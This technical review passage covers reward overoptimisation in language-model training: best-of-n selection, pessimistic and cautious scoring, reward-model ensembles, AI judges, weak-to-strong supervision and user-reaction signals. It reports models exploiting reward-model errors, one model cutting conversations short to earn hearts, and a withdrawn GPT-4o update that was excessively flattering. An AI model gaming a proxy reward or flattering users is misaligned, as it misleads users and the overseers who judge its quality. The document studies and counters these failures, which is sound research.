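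Huang and colleagues show that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate, so best-of-n can't be safe at large n for every reward model. This is a worst-case result, and a particular reward model may do fine. They also show that even with the ideal n, best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method. In the worst case, making ε 1,000 times smaller reduces best-of-n's shortfall only about 100 times. The disadvantage disappears when the target doesn't make any single output vastly more likely than the base model does. Tasks with answers that are simply right or wrong meet this condition.

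Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or has a single turning point. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows the true reward to rise forever.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that an output is good if its score lies between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.999th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-30 then returns a good output 93% of the time, best-of-3,000 only 8% of the time, and best-of-300,000 95% of the time, so there are two turning points. A single turning point is guaranteed if quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases. Many reward models seem to fit this description, but a developer should check that theirs does before relying on it.

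### Tuning the strength of selection

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds it from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true one. The true scores could come from an AI judge or from a reward model too large for everyday use. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a percentile $u$ and looks for the n at which

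$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The left-hand side shows whether a slightly larger n would help or hurt. Raising n moves probability from outputs below percentile $e^{-1/n}$ to those above it, which is the 90th percentile for n = 10. At the best n, this shift no longer changes the average true reward.

For example, suppose an output's quality equals its reward percentile up to 0.95, and the top 5% of outputs are worthless. Average quality is 0.45 without selection and peaks at 0.62 with best-of-4. Best-of-16, which few developers would consider aggressive, averages 0.39, worse than no selection, and best-of-64 averages 0.04.

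HedgeTune can also tune Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of scores. Tuned soft best-of-n gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger one and used them to select from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, the tuned methods kept it at its peak. Some proxies were so poor that using the base model without them worked best.

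To learn whether n = 1,000 is safe, a developer using this method has to know the true quality of roughly the top 0.1% of outputs by reward. These scores are the hardest to get, because a random sample of a few thousand outputs contains only a handful from that group. The method also sets one n for all prompts, although quality may peak at different values for different prompts. A developer can learn much the same thing without this method by trying five or six values of n on a few hundred prompts and comparing the results.

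### Pessimism by rejection sampling

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward/β), so one wildly overrated output can take over the whole distribution. Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence in the objective with the χ² divergence, which is based on the squared change in each output's relative probability. The solution becomes

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

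where the cut-off λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier now grows in a straight line with the score. In the earlier example, A, B and C have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.625, and the new probabilities are 0%, 45% and 55%. Now add an output that the base model writes once in a million times and that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10. Under the exponential rule with the same β, it would be returned almost every time. Under the straight-line rule, its probability is 0.004%.

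The procedure, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, has four steps:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off at which the average multiplier over these outputs is 1.
3. Accept or reject outputs one at a time. The chance of acceptance is the output's multiplier divided by the largest multiplier possible.
4. Return the first output accepted.

A larger n only brings the procedure closer to the distribution above, so for a given β the true reward can't fall below a certain level, however large n becomes. With the right β, the guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant factor. But the right β depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, and a developer knows neither.

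Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base model and n = 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy from the base model, with a margin of about 1 for each figure.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
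| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two best. Using a better reward model brought much larger gains than using a better selection rule. The test conditions also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples, far more than a sensible user would draw.

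### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

The χ² rule holds back every high-scoring output, including ordinary ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and lower the scores of unusual outputs only. They train a small network to predict the internal state of the reward model as it reads ordinary answers from the base model. The network predicts badly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error is larger for unusual answers. They subtract the squared error, times a chosen weight, from each answer's score and select the answer with the highest remaining score. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no human judgements.

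Reinforcement learning researchers had long used the same kind of prediction error as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore. Yu and colleagues call their penalty caution because it has the opposite effect.

They tested it with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the same small OASST reward model, and trained the predictor only on school mathematics (GSM8K). Each cell below shows accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

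| Task | Reward model | Reward model and caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Other reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On school mathematics, caution nearly eliminated the decline. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 15.5%, but that compares caution at its best n with the plain reward model at its worst. The difference is 9.6 percentage points when both use n = 512, and 3.3 points when each uses its best n.

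On the two unfamiliar tasks, caution reduced the decline but didn't stop it, and selection worked better without the reward model. The reward model was evidently poor at recognizing correct answers on these tasks. It is less clear what caution adds to a good reward model.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top choice was a long, wrong answer that also ignored the required format. With caution, the top choice was short, correct and properly formatted. The predictor was trained mostly on answers in that format, so it would penalise answers in other formats whether they were right or wrong. Caution could also reject an unusually good answer because few others resemble it.

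### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any output on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. They changed only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the last layer. Then they tried three ways of combining the scores:

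- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose five reward models score two answers. The first answer gets 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the second gets 1.5 from every model. The first has the higher average, 1.8, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher under both cautious rules. Its lowest score is 1.5, compared with 1 for the first, and its average minus half the variance is 1.5, compared with 0.52.

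Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with public models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n up to 12,500, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging still did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 75% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and about 30% higher when they had no errors. Single reward models were already past their peak at n = 12,500, where these gains were measured, so the advantage over a single model with a well-chosen n would be smaller.

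With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

Comparisons made by people gave less encouraging results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the usual test. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

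Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to select the best of n summaries. With a single reward model, the selected summaries had an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting model. Combining five reward models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and combining five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Few developers can afford to pretrain five models for a gain of under five points. They could get some of the same variety by starting from public models of different families, though the study didn't test this.

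Even the separately pretrained ensembles shared errors. When the researchers trained a chat model against one, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Another model, trained to keep its summaries factually accurate, wrote shorter ones and left out the numbers.

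Taking the lowest of five scores doesn't help when all five reward models overrate lists. Because the models learned from the same data, they can err in the same direction on outputs unlike any in it. This probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which affect each reward model somewhat differently, while human raters have habits that every reward model can learn.

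### Detecting the decline in practice

The proxy reward keeps rising even when quality falls, so a developer has to measure quality independently, either at several values of n in best-of-n sampling or on checkpoints saved during training.

A second reward model is the cheapest such measure, but it has to be different enough from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained models with both a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimisation. The second scorer should therefore have different training data and, if possible, a different base model. Splitting one set of comparisons between two reward models is better than nothing, but both halves reflect the same raters' habits.

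Disagreement between two reward models can also be a warning sign, even when neither model is very good. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five new outputs for each prompt. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially between reward models with different pretraining. Falling agreement means that the language model is now producing outputs that at least one reward model scores unreliably. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable, because both models may make the same error.

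Fresh human comparisons are the most direct test of whether quality has fallen. Raters should compare the current version with an earlier steered version rather than with the base model, since a model that is past its peak can still beat the base model easily. If people would choose the newer version only 45% of the time, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At $1 to $10 per comparison, the test costs $800 to $8,000, so it makes sense to save it for versions the second scorer has flagged and the one to be released. Raters also need enough time and information to check the answers.

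Simple counts can reveal a problem before either test does. Useful ones include average length, the share of answers with lists or headings, the amount of text copied from the prompt, and how often the same phrases recur. Changes in tone are harder to count, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a publicly released GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering. The counts should start with the base model's outputs, because the training comparisons may not reveal the problem in advance. Lists, for example, were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

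A change in style isn't necessarily a fault, since some questions need longer answers. To check whether the new answers are better apart from their length, a developer can have people compare old and new answers of similar length. If people no longer prefer the new ones, length explains the higher score. The developer can then correct the reward model with comparisons in which the shorter answer is better, and return the model being trained to a version from before the drift began. Because quality changes slowly near its peak, going back slightly too far does little harm.

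## Replacing human raters with AI judges or weaker models

Human comparisons cost $1 to $10 each, and developers need new ones as their models change. An AI judge can make each comparison for a few cents. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge labels the comparisons, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022 with a mixture of human and AI labels, which left open how well AI labels would work alone.

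### How an AI judge labels a comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, label each pair of outputs as follows:

1. Write a prompt that explains the task, shows both outputs and asks which is better, 1 or 2.
2. Have the judge write out its reasoning, and add the reasoning to the prompt.
3. Read off the probabilities that the judge gives to the tokens "1" and "2", and rescale them to add up to one.
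4. Repeat with the outputs in the opposite order, and average the two results.

Suppose the judge gives output A an 80% chance of winning when it sees A first and 40% when it sees A second. The reward model learns to predict the average, 60%, instead of a certain win for A.

Swapping the order of the two answers and averaging the results matters because AI judges favour answers in certain positions. When comparing pairs of summaries in both orders, the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model, chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. In these cases, averaging the two judgments gives a label close to a tie.

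The developer then checks a sample of labels against human ones. The largest judge matched the human choice on 76.1% of summary pairs with a basic prompt and 78.0% with detailed instructions and written reasoning. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 randomly varied lines of reasoning also lowered agreement. Newer judges may respond differently, so these settings are worth testing again.

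Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78% with the 73 to 77% agreement among people on the same dataset. This comparison favors the judge, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human rater was highly confident.

### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on the large judge's labels for the same datasets. They then used each to train the smallest PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. Three people ranked each set of outputs, without ties. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named, with estimates for answers of equal length in brackets.

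| Comparison | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

In a third task, which tested replies to harmful requests, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. AI labels thus did about as well as human labels on two tasks and better on the third. Yet the reward models trained on human labels had been more accurate on held-out human comparisons than those trained on AI labels (79.3% versus 74.2% for summaries), so accuracy was again a poor guide to the result of training.

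In this test, a large model's judgement helped train a much smaller one. A judge the same size as the model being trained agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, but people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. During training, the small judge rated each output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities. If the judge gave a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the output scored 7.4, which avoids many of the ties that whole-number ratings produce. People preferred summaries from the model trained this way to those of the previous small-judge model 60% of the time. However, every output in training needs a call to the judge. At an assumed one cent per call, a million outputs would cost $10,000.

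### What the labels cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label costs $0.67. They based the AI figure on two GPT-4 calls, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. They based the human figure on 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words, excluding the cost of training raters.

The same calculation works for any price list. A comparison from HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens. Suppose the instructions add 500 tokens, the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the prices are $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Labelling the pair in both orders then costs

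$$2\times(2{,}000\times\$0.000002+1{,}000\times\$0.00001)=\$0.028$$

The two prices are illustrative, so a developer would need to substitute the prices of the judge they use. Reasoning accounts for more than two thirds of the cost, so a judge that generates long reasoning can cost several times as much as one that answers briefly.

The next table applies these figures to 16,000 comparisons, about the number used to train WebGPT's final reward models.

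| Source of labels | Per comparison | 16,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 2023 estimate for short summaries | $0.06 | $960 |
| People, 2023 estimate for short summaries | $0.67 | $10,720 |
| AI judge, illustrative prices for longer answers | $0.028 | $450 |
| People, at Lambert's 2026 prices | $1 to $10 | $16,000 to $160,000 |

Checking the AI labels by having people label 400 of the pairs costs $400 to $4,000, which is between about the same as the AI labels for all 16,000 pairs and several times more. The check is worth the money because an AI judge can be good at one task and useless at another.

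### Where a plain judge labels badly

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge varied with the type of question. They sampled 500 pairs of answers from each main category and had people check the labels. The judge was right 78% of the time on open questions but did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. It tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

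Their remedy is to have the judge first compare each output's final answer with a known solution and rank every correct output above every incorrect one. The judge then ranks the correct outputs by their reasoning and treats the incorrect ones as tied.

| Category | Plain judge | With answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | not used |
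| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 56.6% | not used |

The answer check raised the cost of labelling nine outputs for one prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Li and colleagues put the human cost at about ¥150 per prompt. (At their own price of ¥6.3 per pair, labelling all 36 pairs would cost ¥227.)

They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The version with answer checks also included extra training on harmful requests. For 240 prompts, people compared the trained models' outputs with the starting model's and separately marked each output as satisfactory or not.

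| Model | Win ratio against starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
| Plain AI labels | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| With answer check | 56.9% | 65.0% |

With plain labels, people preferred the new answers more often even though fewer of them were satisfactory. The trained model added detail to answers that were already good, and some of it was wrong. For example, when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the model added a long, inaccurate commentary.

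The drop in satisfactory answers is only 11 prompts, which could be chance. The automatic tests are stronger evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with plain labels but was still 47.3 with the answer check. Both versions got worse with longer training. The plain labels did improve the score on school mathematics, which is odd because the judge's mathematics labels were barely better than guesses.

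GPT-3.5 is out of date, and the RewardBench 2 results showed that newer judges can be good at mathematics. The failure can still recur wherever a task is too hard for the judge, so label accuracy should be measured separately for each kind of task. The overall figure of 58.6% doesn't show that the labels were good in one category and useless in another.

### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

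According to a common rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but little biased, and AI labels are the reverse. The difference matters because, as the opening section explained, more data cures only noise. If labels have random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and share a bias $b$, the average of $n$ independent labels has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose people prefer plain prose to bullet points 55% of the time, while an AI judge prefers bullet points 60% of the time. A developer wants to know which style people prefer and by how much. The human labels are unbiased, but the judge's labels overstate people's preference for bullet points by 15 percentage points.

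| Labels | Typical error, people | People pick the right style | Typical error, judge | Judge picks the right style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 69% | 18 points | 15% |
| 101 | 5 points | 84% | 16 points | 2% |
| 1,001 | 1.6 points | 99.9% | 15 points | almost never |

More labels make the human estimate more accurate, but the judge is biased, so its estimate converges on a wrong value. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would score bullet points 0.41 above plain prose on the Bradley-Terry scale, when they should score 0.20 below.

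A small bias can still be worth accepting. At $1 per human label and $0.028 per AI label, $100 buys 100 human labels or about 3,600 AI labels. If the AI judge's bias is only 2 points, its typical error is about 2.2 points, compared with 5 points for the human labels. Matching the judge would take over 500 human labels.

In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the small judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time and the large judge 78%, yet the small judge produced a model nearly as good. The number of labels may explain this. If the small judge's extra disagreements with people are random, each of its labels carries about a fifth as much information as one of the large judge's, but the summary dataset has 92,000 comparisons, which is probably enough to make up for the loss.

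The other half of the rule, that human labels have little bias, is doubtful. The summaries in that study averaged 132 characters before training, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels, so both kinds of label lengthened the summaries by nearly the same amount. An AI judge may also share some of the other human biases described in earlier sections, because it learned from text that people wrote and rated.

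Unlike other biases in AI judges, position bias reverses direction when the two outputs swap places. A developer can therefore cancel it by having the judge compare the outputs in both orders and averaging the results, without knowing how large the bias is. This doesn't work for a preference for long answers, and asking the same judge again only repeats the error.

### Dividing the work between people and judges

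Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply pooling human and AI labels, although using both should help if people and AI judges make different mistakes. They trained a reward model on both kinds of labels for the same summaries, and the resulting language model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was within the margin of error.

Choosing which comparisons humans label and which AI labels seems more promising. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of labels, then picked the mix with the best prediction. Reward models trained on these mixes scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on one kind of label alone. In best-of-n tests,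 the advantage was only 2 to 3%. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

To learn this division of labour, a developer must pay people to label thousands of pairs that the judge has also labelled. Labelling 10,000 pairs costs $10,000 to $100,000, which makes sense only if the developer can reuse the result on a much larger dataset.

A cheaper rule is to send people only the pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped. The large PaLM 2 judge did this on 18% of pairs, which would be 2,880 of 16,000 and cost $2,880 to $28,800 to label. But this rule misses errors that don't depend on order. A judge that always favours long answers gives the same verdict in both orders, so people should also see a random sample of the pairs on which the judge was consistent.

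### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

An AI judge is usually at least as capable as the model it helps train. Researchers also study judges weaker than the model being trained, partly because small models cost less to run and partly because people may one day have to supervise models that are better than they are at the task.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. The result is the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovers:

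$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

A student can outperform its supervisor because random mistakes are harder to learn than the pattern behind the correct labels. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of examples at random, a student that learns the underlying rule makes no mistakes. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as always favouring the longer answer, a capable student can learn that pattern too.

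On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. In reward modelling, students that learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

### Correcting the data instead of the model

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. They trained a larger model on answers that a small model had written to school mathematics problems, database programming questions and general instructions. A classifier built on the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the researchers used its choices for several rounds of DPO.

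After training on the small model's examples, the larger model outperformed it. DPO then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers replaced the classifier with comparisons that were always correct, DPO worked well on the mathematics problems.

The cause seems to be overoptimisation. Because the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a large penalty β to avoid learning the classifier's mistakes. That penalty also kept the model close to its starting point, even though the model had learned so many errors from the examples that it needed to change a lot.

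Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to correct the example answers:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, which it has not seen.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the new one wins, changing at most 15% of the dataset and starting with the most confident choices.
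5. Train a new model on the corrected data, starting again from the pretrained model, and repeat.

A poor supervisor is good enough because the dataset improves as long as the supervisor does better than guessing. For example, if only the new answer is right on 100 prompts and only the old answer is right on another 100, a supervisor that picks correctly 70% of the time gains 70 right answers and loses 30. The supervisor's choices still matter, since replacing answers without any comparison made the models worse.

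This procedure did better than DPO in all four settings with small-model supervisors. Each new model starts from scratch, so it doesn't build on the previous model's errors. It can also move far from the first model because there is no β limiting the distance.

The researchers also tested the method with people working under time pressure. Paid workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. One worker mistook "random forest", a machine learning method, for an unmapped wood. Other workers had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison and made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B and used GPT-4o to judge the results.

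Here DPO did improve the model, quickly at first and then levelling off with a small β, and slowly with a large one. Correcting the data brought larger gains. The results resembled the earlier runs with poor examples but reliable comparisons, which suggests that even hurried people could tell which answer was better. The human experiment is therefore good evidence for repairing bad examples, but it provides little evidence about DPO with bad comparisons. Some of the gain may also come from length, because the workers' answers were much shorter than GPT-4's and an AI judge may favour longer ones.

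### Giving confident labels more weight

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report much better results with far smaller supervisors. They trained reward models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels. They then used these models to label the other 70%, and trained larger models on the new labels with DPO or one of two variants.

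The method multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the gap between the small model's two scores. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer is better, the weight is $2p-1$. A gap of 0.2 gives $p$ = 55% and a weight of 0.10, while a gap of 3 gives $p$ = 95% and a weight of 0.91. The same factor appeared earlier as a measure of how much of a real preference survives in noisy labels, so the method weights each label roughly in proportion to the information it carries, provided the small model's confidence is justified. If the small model is confident but wrong, the label still gets nearly full weight.

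The small models agreed with human labels only 63 to 69% of the time on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Even so, their weighted labels beat human labels for the same pairs by an average of 3.3 percentage points across three datasets, three training methods and two large models. Without weights, the small models' labels did about as well as the human ones.

These scores come from a separate reward model, which measured how often it rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's. There are several reasons for caution:

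- Each result comes from a single training run, and no people judged the outputs.
- The starting models differed. Before DPO, each large model trained on the answers that its own labels marked as better, so the scores measure progress from different baselines.
- The weights help by playing down close calls, and the main comparisons don't give human labels the same help.

In the headline result, using 20% of the human labels scored 70.3% and using all of them scored 69.7%, which is too close to separate with one run each. That 20% was 34,000 comparisons, which would cost at least $34,000 to collect today. The method looks useful for a developer who already has a large human dataset and wants to extend it to more pairs of the same kind. Its benefit to someone with a few thousand labels is less clear.

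Weighting by the supervisor's confidence also can't prevent all of the student's confident errors. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) count the cases in which the strong student is confidently wrong about a pair while the weak supervisor is close to undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it involves no intent to deceive. The variance of the student's predictions was more closely linked to these errors than the other quantities they measured. A developer should therefore check the student's confident answers as well as the supervisor's.

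### Labels on unfamiliar datasets

Most of these experiments test the student on the same kind of data it trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also tested reward models on other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness, including HelpSteer3, and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, a small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from half of the original labels, human or otherwise, and relabelled the other half. An 8-billion-parameter student then trained on the new labels.

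On the dataset it was trained on, the average student was only 1.0 point less accurate than a model of the same size trained on the original labels. On the other datasets in the same category, it was 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on those datasets' own original labels. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of those points to the weak labels, so about 5.2 points would have remained with the original labels. Most of the loss came from the change of dataset, which brought new prompts, styles of answer and labelling rules.

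The students were still usually more accurate than the small models that supervised them. In the published results, the plain student did better in 22 of 24 transfers to another dataset, tied in one and was 0.04 points behind in the other. "Fail" in the title is accurate when the students are compared with a model trained for the new dataset, but too strong when they are compared with the small model.

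Le and colleagues narrow the gap by penalising changes in the student's hidden states during training. They compare the student's hidden states on each answer with those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model and add the squared difference to the training loss. This cut the gap on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points and added about 14% to training time in one run. But with the penalty, one student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on another helpfulness dataset, compared with 0.04 points without it.

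### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what the supervisor had learned and in how the researchers measured success.

| Study | Supervisor learned from | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Labels for the same kind of comparison | Share of gap recovered | About 10% |
| Ye and colleagues | Correct answers paired with a small model's early attempts | Correct answers, or an AI judge | DPO adds little |
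| Afzali and colleagues | 30% of the dataset's human labels | Score from another reward model | Slightly better than human labels |
| Le and colleagues | Half of the dataset's labels | Accuracy on the same and other datasets | Close to the ceiling on the same data, well below it elsewhere |

Differences in how the supervisor was trained probably explain most of the contrast between Ye and colleagues' results and those of Afzali and colleagues. The classifier that failed was trained to distinguish correct answers from a small model's early attempts, then used to compare pairs of answers from a much stronger model. The classifier that succeeded was trained on tens of thousands of human judgements of pairs just like those it later labelled.

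The source of the pairs also matters. Afzali and colleagues used a fixed set, so the large model could not produce new answers that exploited the supervisor's errors. Ye and colleagues drew new pairs each round from the model in training. New pairs help when the reward model is good, as the section on fine-tuning described, but when it is bad, they allow the model in training to exploit the reward model's errors.

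The tasks also differ. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a small model that can't solve the problem has little basis for choosing between answers. Dialogue preferences depend partly on tone and detail, which a small model can recognise. But a reward model used to measure success may respond to the same features, so a high score from it is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in correct answers.

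Part of the disagreement with Burns and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. The share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers can look poor even when the student has improved, or far too good when the gap is tiny. Le and colleagues report a recovery of about 1,000% for a student that gained 0.8 points, because the ceiling was less than 0.1 points above the supervisor. Accuracy in percentage points is easier to interpret.

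The results under distribution shift suggest spending a developer's limited budget for human labels on the prompts the product will receive. In the tests by Le and colleagues, training on the wrong dataset reduced accuracy more than four times as much as training on a small model's labels did.

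## User clicks, automatic checks and contrasting prompts as signals

Developers can also get a training signal without having people or an AI judge compare outputs. They can record when users click a thumb or heart icon, run a program that checks whether an answer is correct, or give the same model two different instructions so that it writes a better answer and a worse one. These signals cost very little per output, but each covers only part of what makes an output good.

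### Hearts and thumbs

Reactions are free to the developer, and a popular chatbot collects many of them, although most users never react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. About 0.1% of answers got one. At that rate, it would take about 100 million answers to collect the 100,000 hearts in their training data.

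Unlike hired raters, who have to judge every pair of responses they receive, users choose when to react. Heart reactions were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Users also react before they have tried a recipe or followed advice.

A missing heart carries almost no information about whether an answer is good. Suppose half of all answers are good, and that good answers get a heart 0.15% of the time and bad answers 0.05%. An answer with a heart is then good 75% of the time, and an answer without one is good 49.97% of the time.

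Han and colleagues used the hearts as follows:

1. Collect a million answers, 10% of them with hearts.
2. Train a reward model to predict the chance that an answer gets a heart.
3. Divide the training prompts among this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, that learned from expert labels.
4. Draw four answers to each prompt from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and train it on the one its reward model scores highest.

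A training run took 256 H100 GPUs one to two days, or about $18,000 to $37,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The hearts cost nothing, but the other two reward models needed paid experts.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained three models, each giving hearts a different weight, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

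| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from the reward model trained on expert comparisons, so users and experts had begun to reward different things. The score's zero point is arbitrary, so a 16% fall can't be converted into a loss of quality, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that helpfulness was maintained. The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers.

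The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, probably because people give hearts at the end of a conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

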